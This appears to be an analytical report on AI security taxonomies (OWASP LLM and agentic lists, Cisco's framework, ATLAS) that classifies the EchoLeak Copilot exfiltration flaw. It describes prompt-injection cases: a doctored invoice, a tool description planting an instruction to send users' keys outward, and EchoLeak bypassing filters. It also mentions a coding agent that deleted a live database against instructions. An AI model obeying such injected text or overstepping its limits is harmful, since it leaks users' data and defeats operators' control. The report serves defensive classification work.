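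The year in a title may not match the edition of the codes used. SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026* uses LLM06 for Sensitive Information Disclosure and LLM08 for Excessive Agency, which are the 2023 codes. If a record doesn't specify an edition, the best remaining clue is the risk's name or the documentation of the tool that made the finding.

### A wrong table with the right year

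Pinning doesn't help if the original code was wrong. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* printed a table of the new codes, but only the first three are correct. It lists LLM04 as poisoning, LLM05 as the supply chain, LLM06 as output handling, LLM07 as vector weaknesses, LLM08 as Misinformation, LLM09 as Hidden Context Exposure and LLM10 as Unbounded Consumption. SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, lists the risks in the order shown in the first table above.

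The article's text contradicts its table. According to the text, Improper Output Handling fell to tenth place and Unbounded Consumption rose four places, which would make it sixth. The table lists Improper Output Handling sixth and Unbounded Consumption tenth. The names are also unreliable. "Insecure Output Handling" comes from the 2023 edition, and "Vector and Memory Flaws" is in none of the three editions.

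The error has already spread to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the article and repeated its codes, including LLM06 for output handling. A developer who copied these codes into a product would produce labels such as LLM06:2026, which have a valid format and the right edition but identify the wrong risk.

Storing the risk's name beside its code would make most such mistakes detectable. A program can compare "LLM06:2026, Improper Output Handling" with OWASP's list and flag the mismatch, but it can't detect the error from "LLM06:2026" alone. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Citadelo, a company that sells penetration tests, puts the 2026 document at 122 pages, up from 46. Many people will probably take their codes from a summary instead, so it matters that the summaries are accurate.

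Summaries can also misstate what a risk covers. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the embedding category now includes terminal escape sequences, which are characters that control a text display. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this change belongs to Improper Output Handling. The expert ReversingLabs quotes on the point is clearly talking about output handling.

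### Changes of scope

LLM08:2026 (Hidden Context Exposure) is broader than LLM07:2025 (System Prompt Leakage), so a lookup table can translate the identifier but not preserve its meaning. The 2025 entry concerned the system prompt, while the 2026 entry covers anything the application gives the model without showing it to the user. According to Respan, this includes policy text retrieved from a database, workflow criteria and the schemas of the application's tools, which describe what each tool does and what input it accepts.

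If a tester persuades the travel agency's assistant to reveal the schemas of its booking and email tools, the finding is LLM08 under the 2026 edition. Under the 2025 edition, three analysts could all record the edition correctly and still classify the finding differently. One might stretch System Prompt Leakage to include it, another might choose Sensitive Information Disclosure, and a third might decide that no category fits.

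The change also distorts trends. If the agency had 10 findings under LLM07:2025 last year and has 18 under LLM08:2026 this year, the translated chart shows a rise of 80 percent. But if eight of the 18 concern tool schemas, the number of leaked system prompts hasn't changed. In Mann and Christey's terms, the new category subsumes the old one, so a program can translate old labels into new ones, but somebody has to read the evidence to do the reverse reliably.

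Hidden Context Exposure at least has a new name to warn people. Other risks grew under their old names:

- Prompt Injection now covers instructions hidden in images and audio.
- Supply Chain covers a model file that turns out not to be what its publisher claims.
- Data and Model Poisoning includes the use of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to remove its safety behaviour.
- Improper Output Handling includes insecure code written by AI assistants.

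According to Respan, OWASP widened these risks because adding many narrow categories would have fragmented the list. That's reasonable for a list limited to ten entries, but it means two findings with the same name may come from categories of different breadth.

Older labels can be even harder to translate. The 2023 edition listed Insecure Plugin Design as LLM07. OWASP later divided its subject between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. A program can use the pinned label, LLM07 from 2023, to narrow the choice to these two risks, but only the description of the plugin's flaw can show which is right.

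### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records. The classifiers identified 6,639 records, or 86 percent, with enough detail to sort.

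The vote supplied about 75 percent of each risk's weight and the incidents about 25 percent. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* quotes the project leads, who call the list "a consensus product" and didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn it. The incidents could still move a risk when the two rankings differed sharply. Voters put Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by number of incidents and rose from ninth to seventh.

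Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third because it did well on both measures. Unbounded Consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, which Help Net Security attributes to voters' growing concern about cost. The code therefore doesn't show whether a higher rank reflects more incidents, more concern or both.

The classifiers' accuracy is unclear because neither OWASP's press release (2026) nor Wilson's account to ReversingLabs gives an error rate or describes a comparison with human judgments. This omission is serious because even people find it difficult to choose between neighbouring risks. For example, if an assistant invents a software library and a programmer installs it, a classifier could reasonably label the problem Misinformation or Supply Chain.

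MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the kind of check that OWASP could publish. People labelled incidents and settled on consensus labels, and the MIT team compared eight language models' labels with these. The team measured the share of incidents for which each model chose the same category as the people. For ordered categories, such as severity, it also used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. OWASP's risks have no natural order as categories, so the share of matching labels would suit them better.

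A poor classifier would have a limited effect on the overall ranking, since the incidents have only a quarter of the weight. It would matter more for the two claims that OWASP draws from the incident data alone: that practitioners underrate Misinformation, and that prompt injection is rare in the public record.

### Why prompt injection stayed first

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten by raw number of incidents.

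The published weights don't explain how it kept first place. Suppose OWASP had averaged the ranks, with the lowest result winning. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents, so its best possible score is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

OWASP describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the risk near the top on which the vote and the incidents agree. If it ranked second on both, its score would be 2 and it would place first overall. It would also place first overall if it ranked third on both.

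OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks, or adjusted the result by judgment. If it gave each risk a vote score *V* and an incident score *D* on the same scale, prompt injection (P) would stay ahead of Sensitive Information Disclosure (S) as long as

0.75(*V*<sub>P</sub> − *V*<sub>S</sub>) > 0.25(*D*<sub>S</sub> − *D*<sub>P</sub>).

Its lead in the vote would have to be more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. That is quite possible if voters put it far ahead, but OWASP's press release gives neither the scores nor the formula.

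OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its argument that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be part of the explanation. A filter that blocks a malicious email leaves nothing to report, and an assistant that cannot send data will cause little harm even when an attacker fools it.

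But the argument should also apply to other risks that worry practitioners. Voters ranked Sensitive Information Disclosure near the top, and companies surely spend money to prevent leaks, yet there are still many incidents. For the argument to hold, defences against injection would have to be much more effective than defences against leaks. Wilson's view makes that hard to believe. He told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving faster than models are getting better at detecting them.

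Another possible explanation is how the databases collect their entries. A public vulnerability database mostly records flaws in products that many organisations use. If a hidden instruction fools one company's private assistant, there may be no product to list, and the company has little reason to publicise its mistake. A database of harms has a different bias, because its entries start from damage that somebody noticed. A news report about the travel agency might mention the leaked passenger list but not the invoice.

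The structure of OWASP's list would make this worse. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition arranges the risks in three rings. The outer ring contains prompt injection and the other ways into a system. The middle ring contains risks that spread or amplify an attack, including Excessive Agency. Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation are at the centre, as the final impacts. One attack can pass through all three rings. If the classifiers assigned only one risk to each incident and the record described only the impact, the injection would not be counted.

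This would also explain Misinformation's high position, because a wrong answer that costs somebody money is easy to see and report. It doesn't explain Excessive Agency, which is in the middle ring but still ranked high by number of incidents.

OWASP could test the explanations by taking a sample of the 6,639 incidents it already has and labelling every step in each, instead of choosing one risk per incident. If injection often appears as an earlier step, the original count missed it. If it rarely appears, the remaining possibilities are that defences are good or that some incidents never became public, and companies' private logs would help to distinguish between these.

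Recording problems currently seem at least as likely an explanation as the defence effect, so the count is weak evidence that defences work. Invicti nevertheless concludes that they do. Citadelo goes further and calls successful injections "increasingly rare", but showing a trend requires at least two measurements, and the 2026 edition is the first to use incident data.

There was still a good case for keeping prompt injection first, based on how language models work rather than on the number of incidents recorded in databases. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, and nobody has found a reliable way to separate them.

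### The boundary with the agentic list

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The project leads told Help Net Security that the LLM list covers a model as a component of an application. Once a model can use tools, remember earlier sessions and affect other systems, its risks belong on the agentic list.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* turns this into three questions about any AI component: whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change and what depends on that. The travel agency's assistant can call tools, and its emails have consequences outside the company. If it keeps no information between sessions, it has two of the three features, and OWASP's sentence doesn't make clear whether two are enough.

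The case is difficult because the LLM list also covers tools. Excessive Agency, now third, is the risk that a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Citadelo gives the example of an assistant that summarises email but can also send it. The travel agency's assistant has nearly the same flaw.

The finding about the doctored invoice can therefore take labels from both lists:

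- **LLM list, 2026 edition:** LLM01 for the hidden instruction, LLM03 for the unrestricted power to send email, and LLM02 for the leaked passenger list.
- **Agentic list, 2026 edition:** ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, because the instruction replaces the assistant's task with the attacker's, and ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, because the assistant uses its email tool to carry out that task.

A comparison of the lists summarised on daily.dev pairs prompt injection with goal hijacking and excessive agency with tool misuse. The paired terms are close in meaning but not equivalent. For example, a reviewer who sees in an assistant's settings that it may email any address can report excessive agency before any attack takes place. Tool misuse occurs when someone exploits that permission. A program that treated the two terms as synonyms would record a weakness as an attack, or an attack as a weakness.

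OWASP advises reading both lists. This is sensible for someone designing a system, but a dashboard should count the invoice as one finding with five labels. If it adds up the labels, a single flaw will look like five problems, and a company that adopts the agentic list will seem to have become less secure.

Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 mapped eight incidents to the LLM and agentic lists. OWASP assigned LLM06, LLM02 and ASI02 to the breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate parts of the work. The LLM06 label is debatable, because Excessive Agency describes an application whose owner gave it too much power, and here the attackers were using the AI as a tool. The code also comes from the 2025 edition, and in the current list LLM06 refers to Unbounded Consumption.

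## Cisco's own taxonomy and its mappings to the public ones

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests AI systems and filters their inputs and outputs. It checks for prompt injection and poisoned models, but also for hate speech and unauthorised medical advice, which have no specific category in ATLAS or the OWASP lists. In December 2025, Cisco published its own taxonomy to cover all of these with one set of codes. Cisco had contributed to the public frameworks and still maps its codes to them.

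### Why Cisco wrote its own

Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI security research, calls the existing frameworks "insufficient" in Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI*. One of her team's main complaints, in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, is that other frameworks separate attacks on a system from the harmful content it produces. Separate vocabularies make it easy to miss that an attacker may use an attack to get harmful content, for example by injecting a prompt that makes a chatbot write hate speech.

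There is also an engineering reason, which became clearer when Cisco revised the taxonomy about nine months later. The first version had separate objectives for prompt injection and jailbreaking. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* concedes that five researchers sorting the hardest attacks between the two would probably disagree, and that the overlap made detection less reliable. A detector learns from labelled examples, so if near-identical attacks carry different labels, it has to learn a distinction that the labellers could not apply consistently. Version 2 merges the two objectives. ATLAS has a similar overlap between AML.T0051.000 and AML.T0054, but Cisco can't merge those entries on its own.

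Cisco's products already used a private taxonomy mapped to public ones, so the company wasn't abandoning public labels in December. Axios reported that Cisco's researchers were working with standards groups to adopt one another's proposals, so Cisco wasn't necessarily competing with the public bodies either.

### From OB-001 to a sub-technique

The first version has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. An objective is what the attacker wants, much like a tactic in ATLAS. The codes are nested, so the first number in a technique's code is the number of its objective. Suppose a customer of the travel agency types a disguised instruction into the assistant's chat window:

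| Level | Code (version 1) | Name | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | OB-001 | Goal Hijacking | The customer wants the assistant to abandon its task |
| Technique | AITech-1.1 | Direct Prompt Injection | The customer types the instruction as a user |
| Sub-technique | AISubtech-1.1.2 | Obfuscation | The instruction is disguised |
| Procedure | None | – | The disguise is Base64, a way of encoding text |

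Cisco doesn't catalogue procedures because there are too many and they change too quickly.

The doctored invoice would be classified in a neighbouring branch, under AISubtech-1.2.2, the obfuscated form of *indirect* injection. ATLAS requires two labels for this, one for the injection and one for the white text. Cisco's taxonomy requires only one, but it lists "Obfuscation" separately under direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking, so counting disguised attacks means adding the findings under all three codes.

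The framework's 112 sub-techniques include 25 categories of harmful content, all under AITech-15.1, Harmful Content. Cisco defines a sub-technique as a variant of an attack method, but Profanity and Hallucinations / Misinformation describe a model's output, and a model can hallucinate without an attacker. Excluding the 25 content categories leaves 87 sub-techniques to compare with those in ATLAS.

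Each technique also belongs to exactly one objective, even when it serves several. Cisco files Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise, although its report describes the technique as useful for nearly every other objective. A dashboard that groups findings by objective could therefore label a chatbot attack that evaded a filter as a supply-chain problem.

The report uses its own codes inconsistently. OB-002 is Jailbreak in the full list but "Data theft" in a worked example, and AITech-1.3 is Goal Manipulation in the list but Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the text. These are probably drafting errors, but a developer who copied codes from the examples would build the errors into a product.

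### Cisco's case for a common risk language

Cisco's report claims that a common risk language makes it easier to link detections, respond to incidents jointly and share information within and between organisations. It doesn't explain how in detail. Suppose a scanner finds hidden instructions in a tool's description before the travel agency installs the tool. Someone installs it anyway, and a monitor later catches the assistant following those instructions. If the scanner and the monitor both record AISubtech-12.1.2, Tool Poisoning, an investigator can connect the warning with the attack. The engineers who remove the tool and the managers who notify customers can also use the same name.

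To help organisations share records with each other, Cisco proposes adding its categories to STIX, a format for threat information in which ATLAS is already available, and sending the records over TAXII, a companion protocol. Existing security software could then receive them.

Cisco gives no evidence that any of this has shortened an investigation. The benefits within one company are still plausible, because a customer can require all its teams to use the same codes. Between companies, the benefits depend on how many adopt Cisco's taxonomy. A bank that receives the code AISubtech-12.1.2 from a supplier needs Cisco's list to interpret it, and is more likely to have ATLAS at hand.

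Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1, an outside standard for evaluating AI agents, would incorporate the framework's risks. They promised a full crosswalk later and gave one mapping as an example. AITech-1.1 corresponds to three AIUC-1 requirements: third-party testing (B001), detecting adversarial input (B002) and filtering input in real time (B005). Unlike a second attack label, this kind of mapping shows readers what they can do about an attack.

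### The products that use the codes

Cisco began adding the codes to AI Defense with AI Validation, the component that attacks a customer's model to find flaws, according to O'Brien (2025), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Generative AI and Agentic*. Three of Cisco's free scanners also use its threat categories:

- **MCP Scanner** checks servers and tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools.
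- **A2A Scanner** checks communication between agents.
- **Skill Scanner** checks agents' skills, such as the poisoned one in the OpenClaw investigation.

Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* describes separate lists of 14 threat types for MCP and 17 for communication between agents. Cisco built these lists into the first two scanners. The *Skill Scanner* documentation includes the taxonomy with examples, and the scanner can export its findings in a standard format.

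*AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) shows a sample finding from MCP Scanner. The description of a tool called repo_search contains a hidden instruction for the agent to read the user's login keys and send them to an outside address. The finding includes that text as evidence, a severity of "HIGH", and the labels AITech-12.1 (Tool Exploitation) and AISubtech-12.1.2 (Tool Poisoning). It has no OWASP or ATLAS label, so a downstream system that only recognises public codes would also need Cisco's mapping.

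The sample also gives the objective as "agentic supply chain compromise". AITech-12.1's number places it under OB-012, Action-Space and Integration Abuse, but supply-chain compromise is OB-009. Cisco says that a technique can serve several objectives, so the finding may be right about the attack. But software that derives the objective from the technique's number would get a different result from software that reads the objective field.

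Cisco's scanner for model files gives each thing it detects an MDL code, then maps that code to Cisco's taxonomy. For example, MDL-019 means that the scanner found a malicious template in a model's metadata, which could run code on the user's machine. It maps to AISubtech-9.1.5, Template Injection. Because the code is separate from the classification, MDL-019 will still identify the same finding if Cisco reorganises its taxonomy.

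However, the codes vary between products. Four of the nine rows in Chang's Skill Scanner table have a different code name or number from the December report. For example, Tool Shadowing is 12.1.5 in the table and 12.1.4 in the report. More seriously, code 9.1.3 means Code Obfuscation in the Skill Scanner table and unauthorised network access in the model-file table of the same presentation. A customer who runs both scanners and searches for 9.1.3 could get a list that mixes hidden code with network connections. A private taxonomy is supposed to prevent this, since one company controls every product that uses it.

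### Cisco's comparison with other frameworks

In its report, Cisco rates its own framework against the public ones. It also rates AI companies' guidelines (omitted here), giving them "No" for unified integration and "Partial" for everything else.

| Dimension | ATLAS | NIST AML | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
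| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-agent/tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-modal | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

NIST AML is the taxonomy in NIST AI 100-2, and "multi-modal" refers to images, audio and other inputs besides text. Cisco gives its own framework seven out of seven. It gives no criteria for "Yes", "Partial" or "No", and several rows are also design principles of its framework. The "Unified integration" row nearly describes the framework itself. A table based on ATLAS's design principles would probably put ATLAS first, for example if it had a row for whether each technique's entry includes the strongest evidence that the technique works.

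The "No" for ATLAS on multiple agents and tools is the hardest mark to defend. ATLAS had added its batch of agent techniques in September 2025, and Cisco's staff consulted the ATLAS website on 13 December, according to Cisco's reference list. Cisco's own mapping also contradicts the mark, since O'Brien pairs the sub-technique Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling with AML.T0086, which covers the same behaviour. Cisco's earlier taxonomy page had mapped attacks on a model's connected tools to AML.T0053 even before that autumn.

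ATLAS should get "Partial" in this row even if a "Yes" requires covering both tools and attacks that pass between agents. The ATLAS additions are mainly about a single agent's memory, settings and tools, and one relevant entry is enough to rule out "No". A "No" would make sense if the row covered only attacks between agents, such as Cisco's Rogue Agent Introduction, in which an attacker adds an agent to a group that trusts its members. Cisco's appendix mentions a gap in "agentic system orchestration", but the row also includes tools.

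Cisco could settle this by splitting the row in two, naming the edition it assessed and listing the entries it counted. Instead, Chang presented the table unchanged at the Cisco Live conference in February 2026, the month MITRE used its agent techniques to analyse OpenClaw.

### What the mappings preserve

In September 2025, Cisco's earlier taxonomy page listed 37 threat categories and gave OWASP and ATLAS codes for most of them. The rows below show very different kinds of match. The last column gives the closest code in the December framework, judging by the names.

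| Earlier Cisco category | OWASP (2025 edition) | ATLAS (edition not given) | Closest Cisco code, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Extraction | LLM07, System Prompt Leakage | AML.T0056 | AISubtech-8.4.1, System LLM Prompt Leakage |
| Model Theft | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | AML.T0048.004 | AITech-10.1, Model Extraction |
| IP Theft | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | AML.T0048.004 | AISubtech-15.1.23, Intellectual Property Infringement |
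| Hate Speech | LLM01, Prompt Injection | AML.T0048.001 and .003, harm to reputation and users | AISubtech-15.1.9, Hate Speech |

Meta Prompt Extraction matches almost exactly in every column, so a program could translate it in either direction. It is the only one of the 37 categories with an OWASP code that no other category shares.

Cisco's Model Theft and IP Theft labels map to the same pair of public codes. If one intruder copies the travel agency's pricing model and another copies its supplier contracts, only Cisco's labels distinguish the two findings. The evidence would still show the difference, but a report that only counts public codes would not.

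Mapping Hate Speech to OWASP's LLM01 (prompt injection) can make a finding wrong as well as less specific, because LLM01 is a type of attack and Hate Speech is a type of output. If the assistant insults a customer who only asked about a refund, no prompt injection has occurred, so LLM01 is the wrong code. Sixteen of the 37 categories map to LLM01, but only two of those are types of prompt injection. The others include profanity, self-harm and environmental harm. A security team that relied on the OWASP column could mistake its chatbot's rude replies for constant attacks.

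The newer mappings that Chang presents for model files are more detailed and add NIST's codes. Template Injection alone maps to five codes from OWASP, three from ATLAS, one from ATT&CK and one from NIST. The table doesn't mark which of these ten codes are equivalent to Template Injection and which only overlap with it.

Some of the mappings are also puzzling. Weight Reconstruction, a form of model extraction, now maps to LLM10:2025 (Unbounded Consumption), whereas Model Theft used to map to LLM02 (Sensitive Information Disclosure) in the same OWASP edition. Both can be justified, since an attacker may need a huge number of queries to reconstruct a model's weights, and the weights are confidential. But a customer who charted findings by OWASP code would see disclosures fall and consumption rise because Cisco changed the mapping. Weight Reconstruction's ATLAS mapping, AML.T0018 (Manipulate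 AI Model), is harder to justify because copying a model doesn't alter it.

Another row maps malicious software packages to LLM05:2025, Improper Output Handling. The obvious choice would be LLM03:2025, Supply Chain, which Cisco uses for the neighbouring category of replaced dependencies. LLM05 was the supply-chain risk in OWASP's 2023 edition, so somebody may have kept the old number and updated the year and name.

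Other codes don't appear in the published lists. The mapping for backdoored models includes AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models, which is not in the July 2026 ATLAS file. For agents, both Chang and O'Brien cite codes such as AAI001:2025, but OWASP's published agentic list runs from ASI01 to ASI10, so a buyer can't look those codes up there.

The December taxonomy is sometimes less detailed than the earlier page. The earlier page had separate rows for SQL injection, command execution and cross-site scripting, which are three ways to attack other software through a model's output. The December taxonomy puts all three under AISubtech-9.1.4, so a customer could convert old findings to the new code but couldn't convert them back.

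### Private codes with public mappings, or public codes alone

A vendor with its own taxonomy can name an attack before the public bodies do. Cisco had a code for tool poisoning in December 2025, about three months before ATLAS had an entry that explicitly covered poisoned skills. Version 2 adds an objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go wrong without any outside instruction. Cisco's example is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

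Cisco isn't always quick to add categories, though. Its first version appeared five months after the database incident without a category for it, and Cisco took another nine months to add one. ATLAS now publishes an edition every month. Cisco's advantage here is that it can include subjects that a framework about attackers leaves out.

Cisco has also written what it calls constitutions, which are long specifications of what each category includes, with examples of what does and doesn't belong. Language models use them to label findings. For instance, if an agent changes its goal because of a poisoned document, the label is Goal Hijacking, but if there is no identifiable outside instruction, it is Goal Drift. Rules like this should help Cisco's products label findings consistently with one another, but other companies' products will benefit only if their makers adopt the same rules.

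Because Cisco maintains its own taxonomy, it has to check its mappings whenever ATLAS, OWASP or Cisco itself changes a list. Its customers have to track the changes too. In version 2, AITech-2.1 changed from Jailbreak to Excessive Agency, and OB-002 from Jailbreak to Agentic Autonomy Failures. Neither code includes a version number, so a dashboard that looks up the current name of an old AITech-2.1 finding will show a jailbreak as Excessive Agency, wrongly attributing an attacker's action to the agent.

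The new name causes another problem, because OWASP's Excessive Agency covers an agent that has too much power, while Cisco's covers an agent that exceeds the authority it was given. The travel agency's assistant, which may email anyone, has OWASP's problem as soon as it is installed, but it would have Cisco's only after it exceeded its authority. A program therefore shouldn't match the two by name.

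Customers also come to depend on Cisco, which decides when the categories change. Cisco calls its framework vendor-agnostic, and the categories do apply to anyone's AI system, but a customer who moves to a competitor may find that the new product doesn't use the vocabulary in which years of findings are recorded. In its data sheet for AI Defense, updated in May 2026, Cisco promotes mappings to ATLAS, OWASP and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework without naming its own taxonomy, which suggests that buyers still ask for public labels.

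Other companies, such as Dreadnode and HackerOne, attach public labels directly to their findings. Their customers get less detail in the label but have one fewer translation to maintain. In a report on how attackers misuse AI models, Anthropic argues that "the shared frameworks we all rely on" need to evolve. Sophos, a security company, wrote its own, narrower classification of how much of an attack the AI carries out. Its categories run from AI-generated, where a person uses AI to produce something like a phishing message, through AI-augmented to AI-orchestrated, where a person sets the goal and the AI directs the attack. A scale like this can be used alongside an ATLAS label.

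A vendor that wants its own categories can avoid much of the damage by labeling each finding with both its own category and a public one, citing the edition of each, and choosing the public label from the evidence instead of a table that maps its categories to public ones. The finding about the poisoned repo_search tool could carry AISubtech-12.1.2 from version 1 of Cisco's taxonomy and AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, from the July 2026 edition of ATLAS. The finding about the insult to the customer could carry AISubtech-15.1.9 and no OWASP code.

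## One Microsoft Copilot flaw described in several vocabularies

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's email and office software. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Its details are public, and researchers, vendors and public bodies have classified it separately, so readers can compare their labels on the same evidence.

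### What the flaw allowed

Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving material from the employee's mailbox, files and chats and passing it to a language model. An attacker outside the company could send the employee an email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions and put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted the address, which sent the information to the attacker. The researchers called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

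The attack got past several safeguards, including filters for injected prompts and for links to outside sites. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025, about a month before Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not need to do anything. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025), who leads the lab that found the flaw, writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

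### The labels it received

Aim Labs coined the term "LLM Scope Violation". Ravia defines it as a situation in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He also calls it an exploitation technique, as does Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But the United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls it a class of security flaw. The term could therefore belong in a catalogue of techniques like ATLAS or a catalogue of flaw classes like CWE.

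Ravia also gives three OWASP codes, LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04, and considers LLM01 the best, but he doesn't say which edition he used. LLM02 fits either edition, because it meant Insecure Output Handling in 2023 and Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2025, and EchoLeak involved both. LLM04 suggests the 2025 edition, where it means Data and Model Poisoning, which could describe an email planted among the material that Copilot retrieves. In 2023 it meant Model Denial of Service, which has nothing to do with this attack.

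Microsoft titled the CVE record "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which names the consequence, and began the description with "Ai command injection", which names the method. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, republishes the record. Microsoft first classified the weakness as CWE-77, Command Injection. The change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CWE-74, the broader Injection entry, replaced it on 20 February 2026.

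Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, saw less novelty in the flaw. Commenting on Ravia's article, he called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He calls the underlying design the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

Reddy and Gujral divide the attack into six steps and give each its own OWASP codes. They state that the codes come from the 2023 edition, although their introduction cites the 2025 edition. When OWASP (2025) released its agentic list, it named EchoLeak as an example of ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.

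MITRE doesn't appear to have published an ATLAS case study of EchoLeak. An Aviatrix report that lists the CVE uses two ATLAS technique names but puts them under the heading "MITRE ATT&CK". Its list also includes "User Execution: Malicious Link" and "Brute Force". The first is odd for an attack that Aviatrix describes as zero-click, and Ravia's account doesn't involve guessing a password.

| Label | Assigned by | When | Question it answers |
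|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Scope Violation | Aim Labs | June 2025 | Method or defect |
| LLM01, LLM02, LLM04 (OWASP, no edition given) | Aim Labs | June 2025 | Mainly method |
| Information Disclosure Vulnerability | Microsoft | June 2025 | Consequence |
| AI command injection | Microsoft | June 2025 | Method |
| CWE-77, Command Injection | Microsoft | June 2025 to February 2026 | Defect |
| CWE-74, Injection | Microsoft | Since February 2026 | Defect |
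| Lethal trifecta | Willison | June 2025 | Defect |
| LLM01, LLM02, LLM06, LLM08, LLM09 (OWASP, 2023 edition) | Reddy and Gujral | September 2025 | All three, at different steps |
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | OWASP | December 2025 | Method |
| LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (ATLAS names, no codes) | Aviatrix | Undated | Method |
| AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection; AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (ATLAS 2026.07) | Nobody (inferred from the definitions) | – | Method |

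### EchoLeak under OWASP's 2026 edition

A lookup table could convert Reddy and Gujral's five codes to LLM01, LLM10, LLM02, LLM03 and LLM07 in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list. The first four still fit the flaw. The fifth was Overreliance in 2023, and Reddy and Gujral used it because the attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the email. OWASP has since replaced Overreliance with Misinformation, which fits less well because Copilot's answer could leak a secret without containing a false statement.

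Starting again from the evidence gives a better result. All the judgments in this table are inferred from the categories' scope, because OWASP has not relabelled the flaw.

| OWASP category, 2026 edition | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01, Prompt Injection | Yes | The email gave Copilot instructions |
| LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | Yes | Confidential data could leave the company |
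| LLM10, Improper Output Handling | Yes | A harmful address in Copilot's answer reached the employee's software |
| LLM03, Excessive Agency | Arguably | Copilot could combine outside email with internal files, though reading both was its job |
| LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning | Arguably | The attacker planted text where Copilot would retrieve it, but no model learned from it |
| LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure | Arguably | The leak could include data that Copilot had loaded without showing the user |
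| LLM09, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Arguably | The researchers wrote the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions |
| LLM07, Misinformation | Barely | The attacker could hide the email's influence on the answer |
| LLM04, Supply Chain | No | No outside component was compromised |
| LLM06, Unbounded Consumption | No | The attack did not exhaust any resource |

Three labels clearly apply, and four more reasonably could. If one analyst records three and another records seven, they may have read the evidence equally carefully and differ only in how loosely they apply the categories.

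EchoLeak is also a borderline case for the agentic list. Copilot could search a mailbox but, according to Reddy and Gujral, could not send email by itself, so it was less of an agent than the travel agency's assistant. OWASP still chose EchoLeak to illustrate the first agentic risk.

### Several correct labels and one empty field

"Command injection" and "information disclosure" are compatible because one names the method and the other the consequence, as with the two ATLAS labels for Dreadnode's attack. Two labels conflict only when they describe the same aspect of a flaw in incompatible ways. Aviatrix, for example, lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", while the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none" in June 2025. Later attacks can't explain the difference, since Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May. Aviatrix is right only if somebody exploited the flaw before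 then and Microsoft is mistaken about its customers, and Aviatrix would need evidence of such an attack to support its claim.

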